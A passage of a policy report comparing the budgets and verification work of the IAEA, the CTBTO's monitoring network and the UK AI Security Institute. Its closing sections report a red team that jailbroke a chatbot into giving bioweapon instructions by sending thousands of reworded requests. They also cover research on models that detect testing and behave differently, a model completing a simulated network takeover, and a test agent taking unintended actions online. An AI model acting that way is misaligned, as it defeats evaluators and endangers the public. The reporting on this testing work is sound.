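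Japan is also expanding its national system to prepare for more work at Rokkasho. In July 2025 the regulator turned its safeguards office into a larger division. The same year, an instrument arrived from the United States to measure containers of plutonium-bearing powder at the new fuel plant, after discussions involving the IAEA, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Japanese organizations.

Other governments, including several in the EU, run support programs that develop instruments, train people and supply expertise for the IAEA, as does the European Commission. The Commission and eight member states have also joined COMPASS, an IAEA initiative to strengthen the national authorities responsible for nuclear accounting. Not every country has Japan's resources, and weak national accounting leaves the IAEA with more work.

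The IAEA's *DIS Programme* lists the outside help the agency needs with inspection equipment, sample analysis and the protection of confidential information. According to its foreword, the safeguards department could not have made all of its recent progress without its partners. Some of these partners are governments whose own facilities the agency inspects, so it has to test donated equipment and control the data itself.

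### Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. It also agreed to apply an additional protocol and to allow extra monitoring, including daily access to its enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA estimated that the additional work would cost €9.2 million a year. That is about $10.7 million at the July 2025 exchange rate, or 5% of its current verification budget, although prices have risen since 2015.

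The arrangement broke down for political reasons. The United States left the 2015 deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits the next year, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring. Ordinary safeguards inspections continued, but Iran stopped applying a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA said this had significantly reduced its ability to verify that the program was peaceful. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still listed verification under the deal among the agency's priorities, but the agency could not restore it without Iran's agreement.

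On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2026). More than a year later it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

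Iran let inspectors return to some sites, and by November 2025 they had worked at many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected, the IAEA (2025) told its board. They could not enter the bombed sites, where Iran had kept its highly enriched uranium. Iran had agreed in Cairo to report on those sites and their material. Its safeguards agreement required it to do so "without delay", the IAEA (2026) later noted. When the IAEA (2026) addressed the board on 2 March 2026, Iran had still provided neither the report nor access to the sites.

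By then even the partial access had ended. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February, and that month the agency stopped all field verification in the country because of the conflict. Inspectors returned to Bushehr about three months later for a single routine inspection, according to the IAEA's June statement (2026). Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites. If inspectors return to those sites, they will probably have to find and measure all the material again, with limited help from seals or camera records from before the attacks.

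The missing uranium includes 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This agrees with Grossi's estimate, reported by the Associated Press, that Iran could make up to ten bombs from it if it chose to. He added that this did not mean Iran had such a weapon.

The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025), but inspectors had missed about 17 monthly checks by mid-November 2026. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* describes a confidential June report in which the agency acknowledged that it could not tell how large the stockpile now was, what it consisted of or where Iran kept it. Satellites could not replace inspections because they could watch the entrances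 to tunnels at Isfahan but could not establish whether the uranium was still inside.

In June an interim agreement between the United States and Iran briefly seemed likely to restore access. It included inspections, and Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Iran replied that the visits would happen only after a final deal, the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

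In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. It said it was still committed to resuming full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. Its security concern is hard to dismiss, since the first attacks began on the day of a planned inspection and the second came during negotiations. But the EU maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency also needs access most when governments disagree about what a state is doing.

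At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they said inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle. In the previous quarter, the agency had inspected only Bushehr. It may need extra money if Iran reopens the bombed sites, because searching damaged buildings and measuring recovered material would be harder than a routine visit. Until then, a larger budget could pay for more satellite images and keep a team ready, but it could not get inspectors into the tunnels.

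North Korea presents the same problem. The agency carries out no safeguards there, and its plans for 2025 included staying ready to return if the government asked.

The United States has also offered a reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's program, nearly twice the estimated yearly cost of monitoring the 2015 deal. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns from inspections confidential.

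## The CTBTO: what a global monitoring network cost to build and run

The CTBTO received about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025 to build and run a network that detects nuclear explosions. Less than a fifth of that went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations. The network is about 94% complete, but many of its older stations need new equipment, and members have frozen the budget at $139.31 million. Because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force, no state can ask for an inspection at the site of a suspected test.

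### How the stations detect an explosion

The network's 50 primary seismic stations, which detect ground movement from underground explosions, are meant to send data to Vienna continuously. The 120 auxiliary stations send data on request, to help analysts locate events the primary stations have detected.

Eleven stations are enough to cover the oceans because sound can travel thousands of kilometers through deep water. Some use underwater microphones connected to land by cable, while others are seismometers on islands that record the tremor when the sound hits the coast. To detect explosions in the air, 60 infrasound stations will measure pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear.

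These instruments can show where and when an explosion occurred and roughly how large it was. The best evidence that it was nuclear rather than chemical comes from the network's 80 planned radionuclide stations. At a typical station, a pump draws air through a filter for a day. The filter is left for a second day while short-lived natural radioactivity fades, and a detector measures the remaining radioactivity over a third. Forty of the stations are also due to have equipment to detect radioactive xenon, which is often the only trace of an underground test because rock traps most solid particles. Sixteen laboratories will re-examine unusual samples.

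Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts need to know how much is normally in the air. In 2025 the CTBTO ran three mobile xenon detectors in Japan to help measure this background, with support from the EU and Japan.

### From signal to bulletin

Stations send their data to the International Data Centre over a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links. In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day, including the results the Centre distributes to states. The links were available 96.6% of the time. This was below the contractor's target of 99.5%, largely because some stations lost power for long periods or shut down for maintenance. Excluding those stations, availability was 99.6%.

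At the Centre, software looks for signals that stand out from the noise at each station and then tries to group those that came from the same event. It relies on a simple relation:

arrival time at a station = time of the event + travel time to that station

The travel time depends on the event's distance and depth. The software therefore has to find the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. With these four unknowns, it needs at least four stations if it uses only arrival times, and more stations make the answer more precise. In 2025 the members' technical experts agreed to adopt a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, for this step. It uses probabilities to work out which set of events best explains the signals across the network.

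Analysts then check the automatic results, correct the locations and discard false events. They also try to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which usually produces stronger waves along the surface. Earthquakes also often start far deeper than anyone can drill.

The Centre sends states the checked events in its Reviewed Event Bulletin, but many states are poorly equipped to judge them. According to the CTBTO, about 2,000 authorized users in 153 states could obtain the data in August 2025, but 34 member states had no access. The organization supplies software, equipment and training to help states set up national data centers, and in 2025 it helped Somalia and Latvia do so.

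### North Korea's 2013 test

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, all at the same site. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) lists how the network performed for each test. Pérez Campos directs the CTBTO division that runs the stations.

| Date of test | Magnitude | Facilities installed, of 337 | Stations that detected it | Area of uncertainty, km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
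| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 180 | 22 | 880 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 252 | 61 | 265 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 286 | 96 | 181 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 301 | 102 | 193 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 302 | 108 | 153 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 304 | 134 | 109 |

North Korea's 2013 nuclear test shows how the network detects and reports an explosion. Seismic waves from the test site take about a minute to reach the primary station at Wonju, South Korea, some 450 km away, and more than ten minutes to cross the Pacific. The first automatic estimate of the magnitude was 4.96. States had preliminary results little more than an hour after the explosion, and North Korea announced the test the same day.

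After review, the analysts lowered the magnitude slightly to 4.92. They used 88 of the 96 stations to locate the event within an ellipse of 181 km². This was precise enough to guide an inspection, which the treaty limits to 1,000 km².

The seismic data left little doubt that there had been an explosion, but evidence that it was nuclear came almost two months later. In April a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected two forms of radioactive xenon. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than a thousandth was left after 55 days. Xenon-131m decays less than half as fast, so the ratio between the two changes over time and can be used to estimate when they were produced. The ratio was consistent with a nuclear explosion on the date of the test, and calculations of the wind's path fitted a release from the North Korean site. A reactor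 could have produced a similar mixture in unusual conditions, but the xenon, the seismic data and North Korea's own announcement were together strong evidence of a nuclear test.

The network located later tests more precisely partly because it had more stations. If precision depended only on the number of stations used, going from 22 in 2006 to 125 in 2017 would have reduced the area of uncertainty from 880 km² to about 155 km², but it fell to 109 km². The 2017 explosion also shook the ground about 100 times as strongly, which made its signals easier to time. The CTBTO's background document lists 189 detections in 2017, well above the figure in the table, but reports the same area.

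### Budget and staff

The CTBTO's budget was $139.31 million in both 2025 and 2026. It collects this partly in dollars and partly in euros to limit exchange-rate effects. At the July 2025 rate, the budget is worth about $149 million, or $495,000 per installed station, but both figures include the data center, preparations for inspections and the administration in Vienna.

In July 2025 the CTBTO had 340 staff, 227 of them professionals. Its annual report counts 325 at the end of the year, including 221 professionals, but covers only people on fixed-term contracts. The lower figure is therefore not necessarily a cut. On the fixed-term count, staff increased by 13 during 2025. They work in these areas:

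| Area of work | Fixed-term staff, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| International Data Centre | 103 |
| Monitoring stations | 78 |
| On-site inspection | 33 |
| Quality and performance checks | 4 |
| Administration, legal work, outreach and management | 107 |

Two-thirds of the CTBTO's staff work on verification. The organization relies much more on contractors and suppliers than the IAEA, which spends about three-quarters of its operating budget on salaries and benefits. In 2025 the CTBTO committed $96.0 million to purchases and contracts, about 60% of its spending that year, though some of those contracts may last more than a year.

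The CTBTO's first budget, for 1997, gave the monitoring system $8.21 million, including $6 million to buy and install seismic stations, according to the organization. By fiscal 2006, building the network was costing more than $30 million a year, according to Lewis in *Bush Slashes CTBTO Contribution (Dumb Austerity Measure 1)*.

Of the $3.15 billion that the CTBTO has had since 1997, about 80%, or $2.5 billion, went to verification. This includes $557.57 million for installing and upgrading stations. For every dollar spent on installation and upgrades, the CTBTO has spent about $3.50 on other verification work, such as operating the stations, transmitting and analyzing their data, and preparing for inspections.

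The total underestimates what a similar network would cost now, because it adds up almost three decades of spending without adjusting for inflation and leaves out what host states have spent. Mayhew and Höfter point out in *Navigating the CTBTO* that the organization also incorporated some existing national stations rather than building every one, which got the network running sooner but left it with older equipment.

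### The state of the network

By June 2025 the CTBTO had installed 301 stations and certified 292 of them as meeting its technical standards. By the end of the year it had certified one more, in China, and the number installed had not changed. Of the other 20 planned stations, two were under construction, contracts for five were being negotiated, and work on the remaining 13 had not started.

| Type | Planned | Installed | Certified | Data availability, 2024 |
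|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 46 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 117 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Underwater sound | 11 | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide, particles | 80 | 73 | 73 | 95.5% |
| Xenon systems at radionuclide stations | 40 | 32 | 26 | 87.3% |

The last column gives the share of the expected data that certified stations supplied. A figure of 84% is less serious for auxiliary seismic stations, which usually have other stations nearby, than for underwater stations. There are only 11 underwater stations, and one broken cable can leave a large area of ocean with much weaker coverage. The CTBTO planned to repair a broken cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean in 2026, after inspecting a ship for the job and ordering a new section of cable.

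Local institutions do most of the daily work at the stations. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had contracts covering 151 stations, and many of these contracts were with the operators who look after the equipment. CTBTO staff and subcontractors helped with repairs or other technical work at more than 130 stations that year. They also made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it, including some in Australia, Canada and Japan.

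Getting spare parts to a remote site can be difficult. The CTBTO handled 381 shipments in 2025 and sent most of them to 63 countries that host its stations. A host state can hold up a repair by taxing the equipment or leaving it in customs. Agreements with the CTBTO are supposed to prevent this, but only 42 of the 89 host states have one in force.

Sundod, Pereira and colleagues (2026), who work on the monitoring system, describe aging equipment and harsh conditions at the auxiliary seismic stations, many of which get little money from their host states. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help support auxiliary stations in poorer countries. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan started working again in 2025, and the CTBTO bought new equipment for five others. Donations can get individual stations working again, but they are a weak way to fund a network that has to work everywhere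 at once.

### Upkeep against construction

In 2025 the CTBTO certified one new station and worked on 62 projects to replace major equipment at existing ones, finishing 13 by the end of the year. Operators answering a CTBTO survey reported that most of their systems had been running for more than 16 years. *The development of a long term strategy* (Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025) classifies 36% of the network as needing replacement or large-scale renovation, and only 4% as still being installed or certified.

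Building new stations and replacing old ones require many of the same engineers and much of the same money. A new station fills a gap in coverage but adds to future maintenance, while replacing an old one only prevents a loss of existing coverage. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar advise against running equipment until it breaks, because spare parts are becoming scarce and a broken station may supply no data for a long time. They also warn that stations built at about the same time may fail together.

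The CTBTO has delayed some of this spending by using durable equipment beyond its planned life, which saved money at first. Its specialists now call the accumulated work "technical debt", meaning maintenance that an organization has put off and will have to pay for later. They have estimated the cost of replacing aging equipment over 20 years from 2026. Pérez Campos and Grobbelaar do not give a total but conclude that the estimate "suggests a critical funding gap".

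Repeating the $557.57 million investment every 20 years would cost about $28 million a year before inflation. In 2025 the CTBTO spent $23.5 million from its capital fund. This rough estimate, based on past spending, may be too high because the $557.57 million already includes some replacements, or too low because equipment prices have risen since the early years.

Members disagree about how much to spend on the network. According to Mayhew and Höfter, some argue that it is provisional until the treaty takes effect and should not receive full maintenance before then. Others reply that neglecting it now will make it far more expensive to restore later, and that it already produces valuable data. Thirteen states, including France, Germany and Mexico, called upkeep "a critical step for the credibility of compliance" in the title of a 2025 United Nations paper, *Sustaining the International Monitoring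 System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban-Treaty Organization*.

States clearly rely on the data, which strengthens the case for maintaining the stations even though the treaty looks unlikely to take effect soon. The opponents still have a point about priorities, since a budget could keep the most useful stations in good order without paying for every one.

In November 2025 members adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 despite "widely disparate views on the budget level", according to *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership* (2025), an account of the talks, which a Philippine ambassador led. The CTBTO's budget had traditionally risen with inflation, but this one had zero nominal growth, so a 3% rise in prices over a year would reduce the organization's purchasing power by about $4.5 million. Members softened the effect by letting the organization keep $12.4 million of an earlier cash surplus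 that they could have taken back. They assigned $9.9 million of it to sustaining the stations, but such a surplus is not a dependable source of income.

Late payment made the problem worse. In 2025 the CTBTO collected about 84% of the year's dues, down from roughly 95% in 2024, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full by the end of December. The unpaid dues came to roughly $24 million, about as much as the CTBTO spent from its capital fund. A member can lose its vote if it has not paid within a year of receiving the bill, which is stricter than the IAEA's two-year rule. The other members may excuse a state that could not pay for reasons beyond its control. In August 2026 the EU said it was concerned about the frozen budget and urged states to settle their debts "without further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure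 mounts on inspections* (2026).

### Paying before the treaty is in force

The treaty requires its verification system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, so the signatories already pay dues. They probably did not expect to still be funding a preparatory body 30 years after the treaty opened for signature. The network has operated provisionally for much of that time. In EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*, Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the CTBTO, described running it "as if we were into force".

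Signing the treaty already obliges states not to defeat its purpose, which rules out a nuclear test, as a group of campaign organizations noted in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). In 2016 the UN Security Council urged all states to give the CTBTO full financial and technical support.

Some states support the network more than the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said in 2024 it was still taking part in the organization's work and had completed its section of the network, according to JIIA's *Preserving the Nuclear Test Moratorium at the NPT Review Conference* (2026). China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and both host stations. Fourteen of the 62 replacement projects in 2025 were at stations for which one of these three countries is responsible.

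States support the CTBTO's network partly because its data are useful even without a treaty in force. The data supplement governments' own monitoring of foreign tests, and 22 states have agreements to use them for tsunami warnings. The CTBTO is therefore a limited precedent for building AI verification before a treaty, since states would have to see a similar benefit in the AI verification equipment.

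On-site inspection has no comparable everyday use. The CTBTO employs 33 people to prepare for inspections and has a training pool of about 240 substitute inspectors. Even if the treaty were in force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 states on the organization's executive council.

The CTBTO scheduled a six-week practice inspection in Namibia for October and November 2026, the third on this scale after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025). Sri Lanka had been due to host it but withdrew in February 2025. For the exercise, the CTBTO tested a complete field laboratory and bought generators and cargo pods for moving equipment by air. Canada agreed to supply two gamma-ray imagers and help pay for shipping.

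Inspections matter because sensors cannot always identify a very small nuclear test. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted one in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, describes the data from the CTBTO and civilian seismic networks as inconclusive. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the smaller the blast, the harder it is to distinguish from an earthquake or a chemical explosion. More sensors might help with future events, but for this one, inspectors would have needed to reach the site soon afterward to look for radioactive traces.

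States could agree on other checks without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the treaty allows them. The equipment would probably be cheap compared with a global network, but each country would have to let rivals into a weapons site.

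### US payments and the threat of new tests

The United States has helped pay for the network since the beginning, although the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. US contributions made up about a quarter of the CTBTO's $128 million budget in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congressional Republicans Seek to Cut CTBTO Funds*. That money would be hard to replace under a frozen budget.

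US governments have often distinguished between funding the sensors and funding the rest of the organization. George W. Bush's administration financed the monitoring stations but not preparations for on-site inspections, the Arms Control Association reported. It requested $14.4 million for fiscal 2006, although the CTBTO put the US share at about $22 million. Barack Obama's administration asked for $26 million for fiscal 2010. Diplomats in Vienna said this would cover only the 2009 dues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Obama Shifts U.S. Stance on CTBTO Funding*, and CTBTO officials warned that late payment could cost the United States its vote.

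In February 2017 two Republican members of Congress proposed to stop all US funding for the CTBTO except for the monitoring system. Funding only that system would be difficult because the stations' data are of little use without the data center and staff that process them. The first Trump administration still included money for the organization in its 2018 budget request. The State Department argued that a weaker network could deprive the country of an "irreplaceable source" of monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Included in State FY 2018 Budget Request*.

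The CTBTO's annual report does not name the members that failed to pay in 2025, but the collection rate suggests that the United States paid at least part of its dues. If the US share is still between a fifth and a quarter, paying nothing would have kept the rate below 80%.

US policy on testing became more hostile to the treaty's aims in late 2025. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and that the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's September remarks, also titled *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the administration took no active steps in 2026 to resume explosive tests, but Kimball believed the White House was still exploring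 its options.

A US test would make it harder to persuade Congress or other member states to keep paying for an organization whose purpose is to end testing. It would also make the network's data more valuable if, as Kimball expects, other countries responded with their own tests. The State Department's 2017 argument would still apply, but mainly to the stations and the data center. Preparations for on-site inspections would be easier to cut, since they are useless unless the treaty takes effect.

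## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has a planned budget of £60 million ($82 million) for the financial year that ends in March 2027. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, without specifying over what period. More than 100 technical staff test advanced AI models, and companies give them access voluntarily. The institute has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and in 2026 politicians and commentators argued over whether Britain should create such powers.

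### From the taskforce to the 2030 budget

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI progress surprised even them. That year his government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the institute in November. This was a single sum to start the work, so it is a poor guide to the institute's annual cost.

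Yearly budget figures are available from 2025. In June 2025 ministers allotted the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A later budget table from DSIT (2025), the science department then responsible for the institute, divides this into £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030. In mid-2026 the institute's website still gave the 2025–26 figure of £66 million a year, although the planned budget for 2026–27 was 9% lower.

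DSIT says the £240 million is "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029–30 than in 2026–27. Without the October money, the institute's budget would therefore have been frozen like those of the IAEA and CTBTO. DSIT's table covers only research and development money, and the department warned that actual spending might differ. The government has since moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as part of a reorganization set out in July 2026 in the *machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

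*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from May, gives a much larger figure of £360 million in government backing, without explaining what it includes. The budgets for the five years from April 2025 to March 2030 add up to £306 million. The total would be £360 million if the taskforce and institute had spent about £54 million before April 2025, and £406 million if they had spent the full £100 million announced in 2023. The £360 million is therefore probably an estimate of all the money from 2023 to 2030. It also happens to equal the £240 million plus the new £120 million, but the article appeared five months before the government announced the £120 million.

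### The extra £120 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, describes the £120 million as an "additional" investment in testing, research and technical standards. It gives no period, although it describes another item in the same package as £10 million per year. On Budget day, 28 October, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, again reported the £120 million as a single sum. Its effect on the institute's yearly budget depends on how long the money has to last:

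| Period the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Total yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million ($245 million) |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million ($136 million) |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million ($122 million) |

The £120 million seems most likely to cover three years, because more than half of 2026–27 had already passed and the institute's existing plan ends in March 2030. That would raise its annual budget by two-thirds. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, £60 million is the safer figure for annual comparisons, with the £120 million shown separately.

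The institute's money was part of a package worth more than £700 million, and most of the rest went to other bodies. The package includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI agents that escape their intended controls. Some of this money may have been announced before. On 7 September, the AI minister promised Parliament £115 million from the defense investment plan for biosecurity and for responding to incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Adding the September and October announcements together could count the same money twice, and neither sum belongs in the institute's budget.

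### Grants and computers

The institute says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, so partners may be providing part of the money. If the institute paid the whole £15 million from its own budget in one year, it would have £45 million left for staff, testing and its own research. It would have more if it spread the payments over several years or if partners covered a large share. Its running costs in 2026–27 are therefore probably between £45 million and £60 million, before any of the October money.

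The institute has access to £1.5 billion of public computing facilities, which consist of the AI Research Resource (a group of supercomputers) and Britain's program for a larger machine. The 2025 spending plans included a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, so the institute may be able to use far more computing power without an increase in its own budget.

The amount of computing power the institute needs depends on the work. Companies that keep a model private usually run it on their own servers, so testers can send it questions without owning a supercomputer. The institute needs more computing power to run openly released models or to train models for its own experiments.

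Using a company's model can also be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three times the institute's yearly budget, though the credits go to a different body. They could also make ministers more reluctant to confront the two companies.

### Staff and pay

The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total workforce must be larger. The New York Times article's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably refers to the technical staff alone. In October the minister also spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

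Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $197,000) a year. Many turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The Star. Someone who gave up $2 million a year would take a pay cut of at least 90%. Some staff call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If they do, the institute could lose them just as they have learned to test the newest models.

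Salaries probably take a much smaller share of the institute's budget than at the IAEA, where they make up 74% of operating costs. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, about a quarter of its £60 million budget. Even after pensions, employer taxes and a sizeable policy team, much of the budget would remain for contractors, computing and grants. Extra money could pay for more staff, but it would do little to help the institute match the companies' offers unless the government also raised the limit on pay.

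Recruiting from industry brings in people who know how companies build models, but some of them then test their former employers' products. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. Few candidates would have to give up that much, but many people at AI companies own shares in their employer.

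### How the institute tests a model

When a company agrees to testing before release, the testers may need two versions of the model, one with some safeguards turned down to measure its abilities and one with the safeguards in place.

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests simulate an attack on a whole company. One requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The model has to plan, use software tools and recover from its own mistakes, so success is better evidence of its usefulness to an attacker than correct answers to exam questions would be.

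A separate group, the red team, tries to get past the safeguards. When a New York Times reporter visited in May, four experts were asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations on the request until it gave them detailed instructions. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's latest ChatGPT. Less skilled attackers would probably need longer, but they could use the same method immediately if someone published it.

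The institute then gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weaknesses and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for the threats it finds. It publishes some results. The company decides whether and when to release the model.

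By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, which shows that its tests find problems the companies have missed or not yet fixed. The models may still differ in how dangerous they are, since a safeguard that holds for weeks offers more protection than one that fails in hours.

The institute is also studying whether models can recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. A model that can do this might behave well for testers but differently for users. Hiring more testers alone would not solve this problem, because a larger team could repeat the same misleading test.

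### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly, because it feared people could use the model to find and exploit security flaws in computer networks worldwide. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Testing may have started before the announcement, so a full evaluation may take longer than six days.

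The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" at a time when such models were already improving rapidly at hacking. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

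Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times. The three successes still show that Mythos could carry out the whole attack without help, and even a low success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. But the simulated network had no security monitoring and nobody defending it, so the test does not show how well Mythos would do against a well-protected company.

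A newer version of Mythos soon completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute then needed harder tests to measure how much better later models are.

The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although this may have been a one-time jump.

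The institute has to keep replacing its tests, whereas the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg of plutonium for many years and its inspectors can return to a reactor with much the same instruments. A budget that only maintains current operations therefore handicaps the institute more than it would a body whose methods last for decades.

### An accident in the institute's own tests

In the summer of 2026 the institute reported an incident in which an AI agent took actions its operators had not intended. The testers had deliberately given the agent access to the internet. The institute stopped all related work, investigated and published the results. OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents.

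The institute is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they happen and isolating agents more securely, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. In his September statement, Narayan argued that existing security practices, combined with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If he is right, better engineering and supervision can fix much of the problem, but they will take some money and staff time away from testing. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, since many real attacks require the internet.

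### What the institute cannot do

The institute can warn a company about a dangerous model, but it has no regulatory power to make the company act. It also depends on the company for access to its models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will offer new models before release or disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

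The US government may influence access too. In October the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Britain's access therefore probably depends on good relations with Washington as well as with the companies. The institute's technical skill makes it a useful partner, and it is much better funded than its US counterpart, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

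The AI Security Institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to The Star. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both can be true if companies discuss their methods but withhold the details. Those details can affect how testers should interpret a result. For example, if a model practiced on very similar hacking puzzles during training, its score may overstate how well it would handle an unfamiliar network.

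The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working method for defeating an AI model's safeguards would help criminals. But outside researchers cannot check unpublished tests, and voters cannot tell whether a company ignored a serious warning. The IAEA also keeps details secret, but it publishes its conclusions every year.

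### The debate over legal powers

One proposal is for Parliament to put the institute into law, which would make it harder for a future government to close it or merge it into another department. A separate proposal is to create powers over AI companies and give them to the institute, a regulator or a minister. If the institute gained legal status but no new powers, it would still have to ask companies for access.

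The Commons committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, several of which directly affect the institute. There is no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to restrict or halt a model's release. The committee also wants independent verification of companies' safety claims and controls on the internal use of powerful models before release. Testing a model just before public release is too late to prevent an accident during internal use.

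In September, some members of the House of Lords called for the government to have further powers in an emergency, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A kill switch would require more than access for testers, because officials would have to know where a system was running and be able to reach whoever controlled it.

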